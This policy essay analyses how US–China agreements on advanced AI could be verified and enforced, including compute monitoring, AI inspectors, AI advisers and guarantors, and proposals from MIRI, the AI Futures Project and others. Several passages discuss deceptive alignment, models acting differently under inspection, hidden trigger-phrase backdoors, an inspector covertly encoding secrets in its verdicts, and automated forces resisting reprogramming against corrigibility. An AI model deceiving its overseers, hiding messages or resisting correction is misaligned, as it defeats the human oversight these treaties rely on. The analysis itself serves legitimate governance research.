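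Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that none of the verification technologies was mature and that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It thinks a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, agrees about a treaty to pause training. On this view, better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

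The joint Chinese and Western paper of November 2026 is useful partly because both countries would have to trust any verification tools that engineers build. Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and then three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also consider how researchers could develop the tools in a way that both countries trust. This could save time later, because each country would have to examine at length any device developed only in the other's laboratories.

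### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better technology will not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. Daley argues that the problems of verification interact in AI, so solving one can make another worse.

Suppose each AI company sends the secretariat a signed daily total of its chip use. The totals show whether the company could have exceeded 10²⁶. After a year, they may also show how often it runs experiments, how often its chips fail and when a large new model is probably due. A rival can combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, and can keep them until it has better software to analyse them. The company's government will fear spying and may offer only quarterly totals. The other side is then less sure that nobody is cheating, and its sceptics demand inspectors. Because inspections are more intrusive, they renew the fear of spying.

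AI speeds this up because the same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocent data. Better monitoring can therefore leave the two governments further from an agreement, even though each side would catch more cheating.

Domestic politics can make things worse. During the nuclear test ban talks, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how difficult it would be in practice. Opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects the same argument about training runs. Somebody has to decide how small an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and a determined opponent can always demand a stricter standard.

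Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to extract the answer they need without the secrets around it, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore those secrets is not enough. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure in six narrow tasks, but Daley says we can only conjecture whether filtering would work against a state.

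The missile inspectors did something similar when they took only a few simple measurements with their neutron detector and X-ray machine. A limit on training runs restricts a single quantity, the number of operations. However, inspectors can easily measure a missile's length without learning the design of its warhead, whereas the records that prove the number of operations may contain the model itself.

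Daley's feedback loop is plausible, but the missile inspections suggest that it isn't inevitable. The X-ray machine caused a serious dispute, but it let the Americans check more missiles while leaving most canisters closed. Better instruments made that inspection less intrusive because they limited what the inspectors collected. The loop is more dangerous when a government hands over a lot of data and the other side gets better at analysing it. This is a reason to fund sealed devices that report very little before funding cleverer analysis.

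Daley also wants American and Chinese experts to test the methods together before their governments commit to positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked for two decades on methods that the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter rounds. The testers would also examine claims about how someone might cheat, using assumptions both sides had agreed on, and would publish their conclusions without details that would help anyone cheat.

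Inspections also need to be fast. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection could take five days to get into the building. In that time, a site with 100,000 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is tolerable if the limit is 10²⁶, but if it is 10²⁵, the company could finish a run that exceeds it while diplomats were still negotiating the boundary of the site. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

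### Between missiles and biology

AI training is easier to monitor than biological research in several ways. Chips do not multiply as bacteria do, and only a few factories make the best ones. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power for weeks, so inspectors have a chance to find it before the model is finished. Unlike inspectors in biology, they would not have to judge intent, because the agreement would require a company to declare a run of 10²⁶ operations whether it was for medicine or for weapons.

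Missiles are easier to monitor than AI because a missile base has one purpose, while a single data centre may serve hospitals, online shops and an intelligence agency. NIPP thinks applying arms control to AI is therefore a category error, since arms control was built to count and cap weapons and AI is a general-purpose capability. It says the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. NIPP is right that counting chips does not measure capabilities. But inspectors can measure two of the inputs it lists, chips and energy, and Daley's agreement would use those measurements to give warning without capping anything.

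A trained model is also a file that people can copy. When inspectors watched an SS-20 burn, there was one missile fewer, but inspectors who discover a forbidden model a week after training ends can't be sure that deleting it will remove every copy. Daley therefore says that a system provides information rather than a warning if it detects a run only after someone has copied the model.

The other difficulty is that researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so a given capability takes less and less computation. If the amount halved every year, to use an invented rate, what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a site with 10,000 chips could do it in a month. Satellites start to miss data centres at about that size. Chips will improve as well, so even 10²⁶ operations will fit into a smaller building. The INF inspectors did not have to deal with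 a similar fall in the materials needed to build an SS-20.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. A ban on a dangerous capability would have to cover smaller and smaller sites as the computation needed for that capability falls, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first at small sites. An agreement to give warning of a rival's most advanced models could last longer, because the largest training runs have been growing. By Ansari's account, the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. These runs should stay easy to notice as long as companies keep needing more chips to get ahead.

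They may not always need a larger training run to do so. Daley points out that a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, can gain new abilities when it has more computation for those steps. An inspector watching only for training runs would miss this change.

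## Why a technology that reasons may need new political structures

Most methods for monitoring a training run measure computation rather than what it produces, so they would work the same way if the chips were forecasting the weather. People who say AI has no precedent because it can reason are worried about what the computation produces. Their argument rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

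1. Past arms agreements dealt with objects that people use. Advanced AI can pursue goals, so an agreement about it must also cover how the systems behave.
2. If AI comes to run armies, police forces and government offices, the loyalties that developers write into it become a constitutional question.
3. AI could itself take part in governing, for instance by checking or enforcing a treaty, and existing ideas about legitimate authority do not fit it.

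### Objects and behaviour

Some past agreements also regulated conduct. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, and the Stockholm Document let inspectors watch military exercises. But these were rules for people, and a government can order its soldiers to obey and punish those who don't. When Germany trained pilots at Lipetsk, German officers had decided to break the Treaty of Versailles. An AI system that pursued its own goals could break an agreement even if nobody in its government wanted it to. The other side would then have to decide whether it was dealing with bad faith or a malfunction, much as the Allies argued in 1920 over whether Germany was unwilling or unable to disarm faster.

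*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews some reasons to expect such behaviour. One is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during testing but pursues different ones in use. Another is a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, optimal strategies tend to acquire and keep power. The proof is about optimal strategies, so it does not show that any particular system will seek power.

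An AI system might behave differently when inspectors are testing it, whereas the length of an SS-20 missile's second stage did not depend on whether an American was measuring it. This makes the inspectors' job much harder, but it does not obviously require a new kind of political institution. Regulators already license new drugs after staged testing, even though they cannot fully predict the drugs' effects. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs would also avoid most of the problem.

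### Who the machines obey

The case for new institutions becomes stronger if AI controls weapons. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of superhuman AI, set out the reasons in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Democracies mostly avoid coups, he argued, because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losers of an election expect decent treatment and another chance to win. A coup also needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. If machines replaced those people, this protection would disappear unless someone had designed the machines to refuse too.

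Shulman therefore wants automated forces to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the usual demand that autonomous weapons always follow human instructions becomes very unstable if all the equipment follows the same general. Shulman added that the machines must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Otherwise a plotter whose orders they refused could change their motives.

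Somebody has to choose those motives. Shulman proposed that rival factions jointly audit the systems, explore how different principles would work in a crisis, and approve the final set by a large supermajority. Changing the principles later would also need broad support. He compared this to American election supervision, which includes both parties because neither would trust a referee from the other. Courts would have to rule on violations very quickly, and countries might need to hold elections more often if technological change became ten or a hundred times faster.

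Supermajorities and two-party commissions are old devices, but here they would control something new. A software update might change the loyalties of an automated army overnight, which nobody can do to a human one. Shulman also worried that a contractor could hide a secret password in the systems it supplied and, in principle, use it to take over the armed forces that had bought them. An aircraft manufacturer could sabotage its planes, but it would gain much less by doing so.

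Defining "illegal" for a machine is harder. In several Latin American crises, as Shulman noted, the president and congress have opposed each other, the supreme court has backed one of them or split, and the army has chosen between them. Automated forces would also have to choose, so their designers would need to settle in advance questions that the constitution may have left open. Resistance to reprogramming also conflicts with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, because a system that can refuse an illegal correction can also refuse a legal one by mistake.

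All this depends on governments automating their forces to a degree that Shulman said in 2024 was not yet relevant to existing systems. Governments could decide not to. Shulman saw the case for that, but thought that in a world with thousands of robots per person, keeping an army without AI would be close to disarming. Any ban would need a way to stop those who broke it.

If two rivals automated their forces, each would want to know what the other's machines would do in a crisis. Neither could learn this from a treaty that only counted the machines. They might learn it by letting foreign inspectors examine the principles the machines follow, but this would also show an enemy how to provoke or evade the machines.

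### An inspector that reports only a verdict

AI could also reduce the danger that inspections reveal too much. The ideal monitors in Coe and Vaynman's model learn only whether a state is arming, but human inspectors remember whatever else they see. Two governments could instead agree on an AI model, install it on a sealed computer inside a data centre, and let it read the code, logs and internal messages. The model would report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and the hosts would then erase it. This would allow inspection of the whole lab while exposing very little information.

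A verdict with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, so a verdict every day for a year would carry at most 365 bits, about as much as 46 letters of ordinary computer text. That is far too little to smuggle out a trained model, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. But it is enough to reveal one valuable fact, such as the starting date of a large training run, if someone has secretly programmed the inspector to use its verdicts as a code. The timing of the answers could carry more information, so the inspector would have to answer on a fixed schedule.

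The accusing side worries instead that the host, which controls the building, could give the inspector false records. The inspector would need to check those records against independent evidence from sealed sensors or network taps.

A verdict without reasons is also hard to act on. Experts could settle the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk because they could examine the equipment. If a machine reported a violation without giving reasons, the accused government would deny it, and the accuser would have nothing to show its allies. If the machine gave reasons, it might reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect. Such a verdict may be most useful for triggering a human inspection under managed access.

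### Advice that both sides can believe

A more ambitious idea is an AI adviser that rivals can each check. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said it could be "absolutely critical" for different parties to be able to trust that an AI is honest. Trustworthy advice could help governments predict the effects of an agreement or judge another state's intentions, and politicians could cite it to defend an unpopular compromise.

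To rely on the same AI system, Washington and Beijing would have to know that it was honest even on questions whose answers they could not look up, that nobody had planted hidden instructions in it, and that the copy advising them was the one they had examined. The country with the better AI would also have to allow these checks without giving away its lead.

Shulman's approach to honesty starts with questions that have known answers. Researchers would use them to find rules of reasoning that reliably lead to the truth, then reward a model for deceiving them while appearing to follow those rules. If the deception kept failing, they would have some reason to trust the same rules on harder questions. He described an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to write working programs that contained hidden flaws. The researchers made some progress in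 getting correct programs without the flaws, but their methods were not perfect.

Hidden instructions are probably the hardest part. A model can behave normally for years until it receives a particular phrase that would never occur by chance. Shulman compared this to Microsoft Windows, in which Russian or Chinese security agencies cannot hope to find every weakness. Access to the source code would not be enough, since people have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software. Two rival governments could retrain the model from the same data and compare the results, but they would be reluctant to share that data. Attestation could help show that the right copy was running, provided both sides trusted the chips.

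The two countries could avoid some of these problems by each training their own system. If both systems gave the same answer, that would be good evidence, just as agreement among scientists of every religion about the age of the dinosaurs is persuasive. The agreement would mean less if both systems had learned the same mistake from similar data. This approach works best when the countries are about equally advanced. If one is well ahead, the weaker country could use its own model to cross-examine the stronger country's model, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Shulman thought this might make up for the gap on some critical questions, though not all.

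These methods are still far from what a treaty would need. According to Rost, tools for looking inside models now work on commercial systems, but they identify individual features and do not explain decisions. Weaker supervisors can only partly oversee stronger models. A government could use a rival's AI as a source of arguments to check, but would be unwise to accept the AI's conclusions on trust.

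Persuasive AI advice could also undermine consent in the negotiations. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Even without a threat, a signature obtained this way would be as weak a sign of consent as Germany's in 1919. The three suggest that consent might count only if the human party had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal.

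### An AI that enforces the treaty

An AI guarantor would go further than an inspector or adviser because it could act on its own findings, for example by shutting down data centres that broke the agreement. If it could do that to the United States or China, it would provide what Baruch wanted in 1946, punishment that no state could veto. The Soviet Union expected the United States to dominate the proposed international agency in practice, and a state asked to accept an AI guarantor would similarly ask who had trained it.

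Rost examines an authority of this general type, a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, such as verifying a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job and tests it against six conditions, drawn mostly from political theory.

| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
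|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for decisions | No human can follow the reasoning | New theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | It could interfere at will, even if it never does | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | It outperforms them at nearly everything, so its mandate grows | Better design |
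| Resilience | Government can survive its failure | Too much depends on one system | Better design |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces sanctions | Overseers cannot assess its work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It must accept limits it could escape | Technical progress, though this is contested |

Rost calls the first four failures structural, meaning that they would persist however engineers built the system. Better design might still fix two of them. Using several systems that checked one another would remove the dependence on a single system, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Those reviewers would be under constant pressure, because an emergency would tempt governments to let the most capable institution exceed its powers and approve the decision later.

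The checks on an AI would also tend to fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. The checks on the bank work separately because outsiders can judge whether it is doing well. Explanations, hearings and the threat of sanctions all lose much of their value if nobody can judge the AI's performance.

Rost acknowledges that the result for legitimacy assumes the system's reasoning is beyond human understanding even with full access. If humans cannot follow it only because they lack the right tools, better tools could solve the problem without new theory. Rost also considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the tests don't fail everything. The mixed results show that the tests can distinguish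 between human institutions, but not that any superhuman authority could pass them.

These problems are much more serious for a guarantor than for an inspector. An inspector that only reports cannot shut anything down, and humans can check some of its findings by re-running part of the computation. Rost similarly suggests restricting an AI authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But a system that is only meant to advise may end up deciding. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted reoffending, but forbade them to let it determine a sentence. That rule works as long as judges can form their own view. If two governments had no independent way of assessing an inspector's verdicts and always acted on them, the inspector would in effect be a guarantor.

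### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this argument starts from the wrong picture of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly but to remain a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

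Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that a system gets much of its power from the people who connect it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting how much power people give them.

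Organisations are often slow to hand over important decisions, for good reasons. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise around it. A system usually has to perform well on less important tasks before it controls anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. In a more recent coauthored paper, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

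Many methods of control already exist. Engineers can limit what a system may access, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and build in automatic cut-offs, like those that stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and although better AI makes deception possible, it also helps them detect it.

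Existing regulators can also adapt. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks than its rival Waymo, which went on to lead the market. Aviation regulators have held AI to the industry's existing safety standards. The essay admits that regulators did much worse with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that exceptional measures could make things worse. The journalist Thompson (2026) took up their question of whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and concluded that its risks justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, falls on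 companies that are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI and expect rivals to catch up within months, so governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions. They would rather make society resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids. They concede that the American government has been poor at this kind of ordinary policymaking.

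Fewer factories make advanced chips than the comparison with uranium suggests, which gives governments some control over the largest training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrating control is more convincing, because a failure at the centre would then affect everyone. Rost makes a similar objection to a single AI authority.

### What each side denies

Narayanan and Kapoor deny both that AI will be an agent that determines its own future and that institutions will give unreliable systems authority over important decisions, so the questions about loyalty and legitimacy should mostly not arise. A later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems, where self-improvement cannot remove them. They add that controlling AI without aligning its goals does not seem particularly hard.

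The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this view, denying that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Shulman also expects change to accelerate enormously once AI can automate AI research, leaving governments much less time to be cautious. Rost takes no position on whether superintelligence will arrive and asks only what would follow if people gave it authority.

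None of them denies that the loyalties of an automated army would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their 2025 essay because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. They argue that countries have little reason to race each other into careless civilian uses of AI, because the accidents would mostly happen at home, as with nuclear power. But they accept that military AI may be more like nuclear weapons, which were the subject of an arms race. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the use of AI in hospitals, courts or ministries requires a new constitutional order, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States and China could manage automated forces with their existing institutions.

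Evidence about how much authority people hand over to AI could narrow the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say the speed of adoption is key to track, and researchers can measure it reasonably well for civilian uses. Armed forces keep much of this information secret, so outsiders may learn late that a government has automated decisions its soldiers used to make.

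## Institutions proposed for AI

The main proposals for governing advanced AI differ in what the United States and China would have to give up. Under the strictest, both countries would stop making AI more capable. Under others, they would give up their research secrets, their right to turn inspectors away, or sole ownership of the leading companies. One proposal relies only on threats, without any agreement.

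### A halt

The fullest draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country, whose members would stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the proposal would exempt things like medical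 systems and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so small unregistered groups of chips would pose little danger as long as training methods stayed the same.

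MIRI relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, sixteen chips could take a week to train a model that requires 10²⁴ operations today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI and into better AI chips.

To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. It cites as precedents the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on some genetic experiments. These are precedents for a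 government or a profession restricting research, but not for the harder task of checking a rival state's restrictions.

Scher, one of the draft's co-authors, is right that measures such as chip declarations and data centre inspections "have been done before to some extent". He called the idea of banning AI research "only a little crazy", but conceded that verifying such a ban looked hard and was one of the plan's weak points. He also compared AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Comparing a market's size with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but the AI industry clearly has much more money at stake.

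Scher's best argument for optimism is that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, is dangerous to its owner. A state that secretly built a superintelligence and lost control of it would perish with everyone else. Neither government would have much reason to cheat if both believed this, but if only one did, the other would still be tempted, and inspectors would have to be able to catch it cheating.

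### Punishment and withdrawal

Members would respond to a serious violation with sanctions first. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The draft calls these "Protective Actions", and the other members would promise not to retaliate or treat them as aggression.

MIRI cites as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. All three were attacks on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. No great power has ever promised to tolerate an attack on its own territory.

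Under MIRI's draft treaty, a member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines, or make them permanently unusable. MIRI acknowledges that it did not readily find anything like this in past treaties. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it was free to build the missiles it had banned. A state leaving MIRI's treaty would lose the ability to do what it was leaving to do, and governments would notice this before they signed.

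MIRI admits that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead and the world would lose some useful AI, and that the political will for it does not exist. It therefore outlines a path from joint declarations and voluntary disclosure, to advance notice of large training runs, and finally to limits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. It expects the United States and China to work on safety in parallel, each for its own reasons, and to use talks to learn what the other is doing. MIRI and Carnegie disagree about whether this would be enough. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

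### Mutual openness

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios, released its plan for superintelligence in July 2026. The group thinks superintelligence can be delayed but not prevented, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that would let both countries take time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

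The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author, Scott Alexander, wrote a small part of the plan. The governments would then move the chips to "whitesites", data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Existing companies would continue to train and sell AI, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together.

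Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would require companies to publish their research. They would disclose how they designed and trained their models, and post logs from their research data centres as the work happened. The trained models and customers' conversations would stay private. Each country, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies while everyone else watched.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that rival companies would make better monitors than government auditors in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If auditors came once a month, a company would have a month between visits to do as it liked. The company might also persuade the auditors that a dangerous training run was harmless safety research. Rival companies would be harder to fool and would have a motive to complain.

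No great power has ever published its research on a technology at the centre of its main rivalry. Kokotajlo's analogy is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies and their staffs were in constant contact. He notes that the Soviets were meanwhile spying on the Manhattan Project and the Americans were trying to stop them. The wartime alliance is therefore a good precedent for close coordination but not for openness, since the allies were hiding the technology closest to AI in importance.

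Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes each government has the strengths of both systems. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but much less suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of military-linked work. The United States has stronger courts and private expertise, but has more difficulty directing companies quickly. This is a serious objection to the plan's proposal to publish research, but a weaker one to the rest of the plan, because the Soviet Union was at least as secretive as China, and the inspections at Votkinsk worked without relying on the honesty of Soviet institutions.

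Chip smuggling could hinder verification even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo argues that it matters more whether Beijing knows where China's chips are than whether Washington does. If Chinese companies have smuggled in chips that their own government can't find, the government can't prove that those chips aren't in a secret project. He favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

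The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using all of the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks it could be done in two years should expect the big open projects to need only months, and so should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument that a deal would be better than no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. If small projects really are that dangerous, MIRI's proposed ban on research looks more necessary.

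### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Under Plan A, the world would keep building data centres, so a breakdown of the agreement would be more dangerous the later it came. Kokotajlo's example is a race that would have taken a year in 2029 but might take a month in 2033. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. American chips might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips unless they kept receiving one from the United States. The two countries could also build data centres abroad, where the other side could seize them without attacking its rival's homeland. American ones could be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

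Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubts that the threat would work. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would be choosing to lose its own, so it might prefer to leave the violation unpunished.

A simple calculation shows when it would. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's project ends in disaster, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *C* the cost of both sides losing their new data centres. Destroying them makes sense only if

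*pH* > *C*

If *H* is 100, a government should act once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 5% when *C* is 5, but wait until it is above 30% when *C* is 30. Kokotajlo expects the economic cost to grow as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. The threat would then be least believable late in the agreement, when the accumulated chips would make a breakdown most dangerous.

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have serious consequences, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He concedes that a new American president might one day announce that superintelligence was safe, and that other governments, unsure but not terrified, might be "too chicken" to stop it. He thinks the world would still be better off than today because it would have had years to study the problem. That may be true, but the agreement would no longer be restraining anyone by then.

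Davidson would rather restrict new data centres and let the software improve. If such a deal collapsed, anyone who resumed the race would first have to build chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own proposal, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and partly because the safest methods may need much more computation.

The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

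### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

The proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, published in June 2026, is narrower. Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what sort of inspectorate a treaty open to many countries would need, and set aside whether the United States and China would sign one. They propose a new organisation that would deal with industry much as the OPCW does. It would model its continuous monitoring on that of the body that monitors for nuclear tests, which has a network of 337 facilities.

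The first layer would be a global network that collected data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteered. The second would be inspections, either routine or prompted by an anomaly or a government's request. The third, which is the new idea, would automatically trigger an inspection if the data showed a suspicious enough pattern of computing, without any state having to accuse another.

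This would remove several obstacles that have kept governments from requesting challenge inspections for chemical weapons, such as the risk of revealing intelligence. The host could also let inspectors in without seeming to admit that the suspicion was reasonable.

Somebody would still have to decide what counts as suspicious. Suppose the network checked 500 large data centres every day and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. That would lead to about 180 needless inspections a year, nearly as many as the industry visits the OPCW made in 2025. Reducing these to ten a year would require an error rate of about one in 18,000, but making the alarm less sensitive to achieve this would miss more real violations. Governments would argue over the alarm's settings instead of accusations, which is probably an improvement, since they could agree on the settings before anyone was under suspicion.

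A great power could also refuse to admit inspectors. The proposal covers how to start an inspection but has no penalty for a state that blocks one, so the penalty would have to come from somewhere else.

Staffing would also be difficult. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which governments could afford if they cared enough. It would be harder to keep the inspectors independent of an industry that wanted to hire them.

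### Shared ownership

Owners can usually find out what their company is doing, so joint ownership might replace some inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal report made the same argument about uranium in 1946. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought suggested a less ambitious model, Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the American member, the company Comsat, started with about 61%.

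An Intelsat for AI would be a joint project led by the United States. Its partners would get a share of the profits and some say in decisions, and the United States would give up some of its freedom to act alone. The partners' representatives would monitor the project from inside. The partners could cut off a smaller member that broke the rules, but they could hardly do the same to the United States, which would probably host the project.

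Intelsat shows that a great power will share ownership of a valuable technology as long as it keeps most of the control. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will cooperate, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI project modelled on Intelsat might reassure Japan or Germany while making China more anxious.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would depart even less from existing institutions. Private companies would develop advanced AI under their own government's regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The model relies on property and company law, which has been tested for centuries. Foreign shareholders would also have a reason to want the companies to succeed.

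However, shares provide only a claim on profits, and only to people who can afford them. A Chinese investor with 1% of an American AI company could not stop the Pentagon from using its models. If the company broke its promises, the investor would have to sue in an American court, and the government could change the law or take over the company. American rules on foreign investment would probably also keep Chinese investors out of the most sensitive companies. Bostrom's model would do more to spread the gains from AI than to restrain anyone, and property rights have never been tested in a contest where one state expected a permanent advantage over all the others.

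### Deterrence without inspectors

Without a treaty, states could also deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, by attacking the data centres.

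Deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires no treaty or membership, and intelligence agencies do the inspecting. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a training run for a dominant AI system may look like any other large training run. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or bomb an ordinary project if it didn't. Sabotage may also gain only a few months before the victim rebuilds somewhere better hidden.

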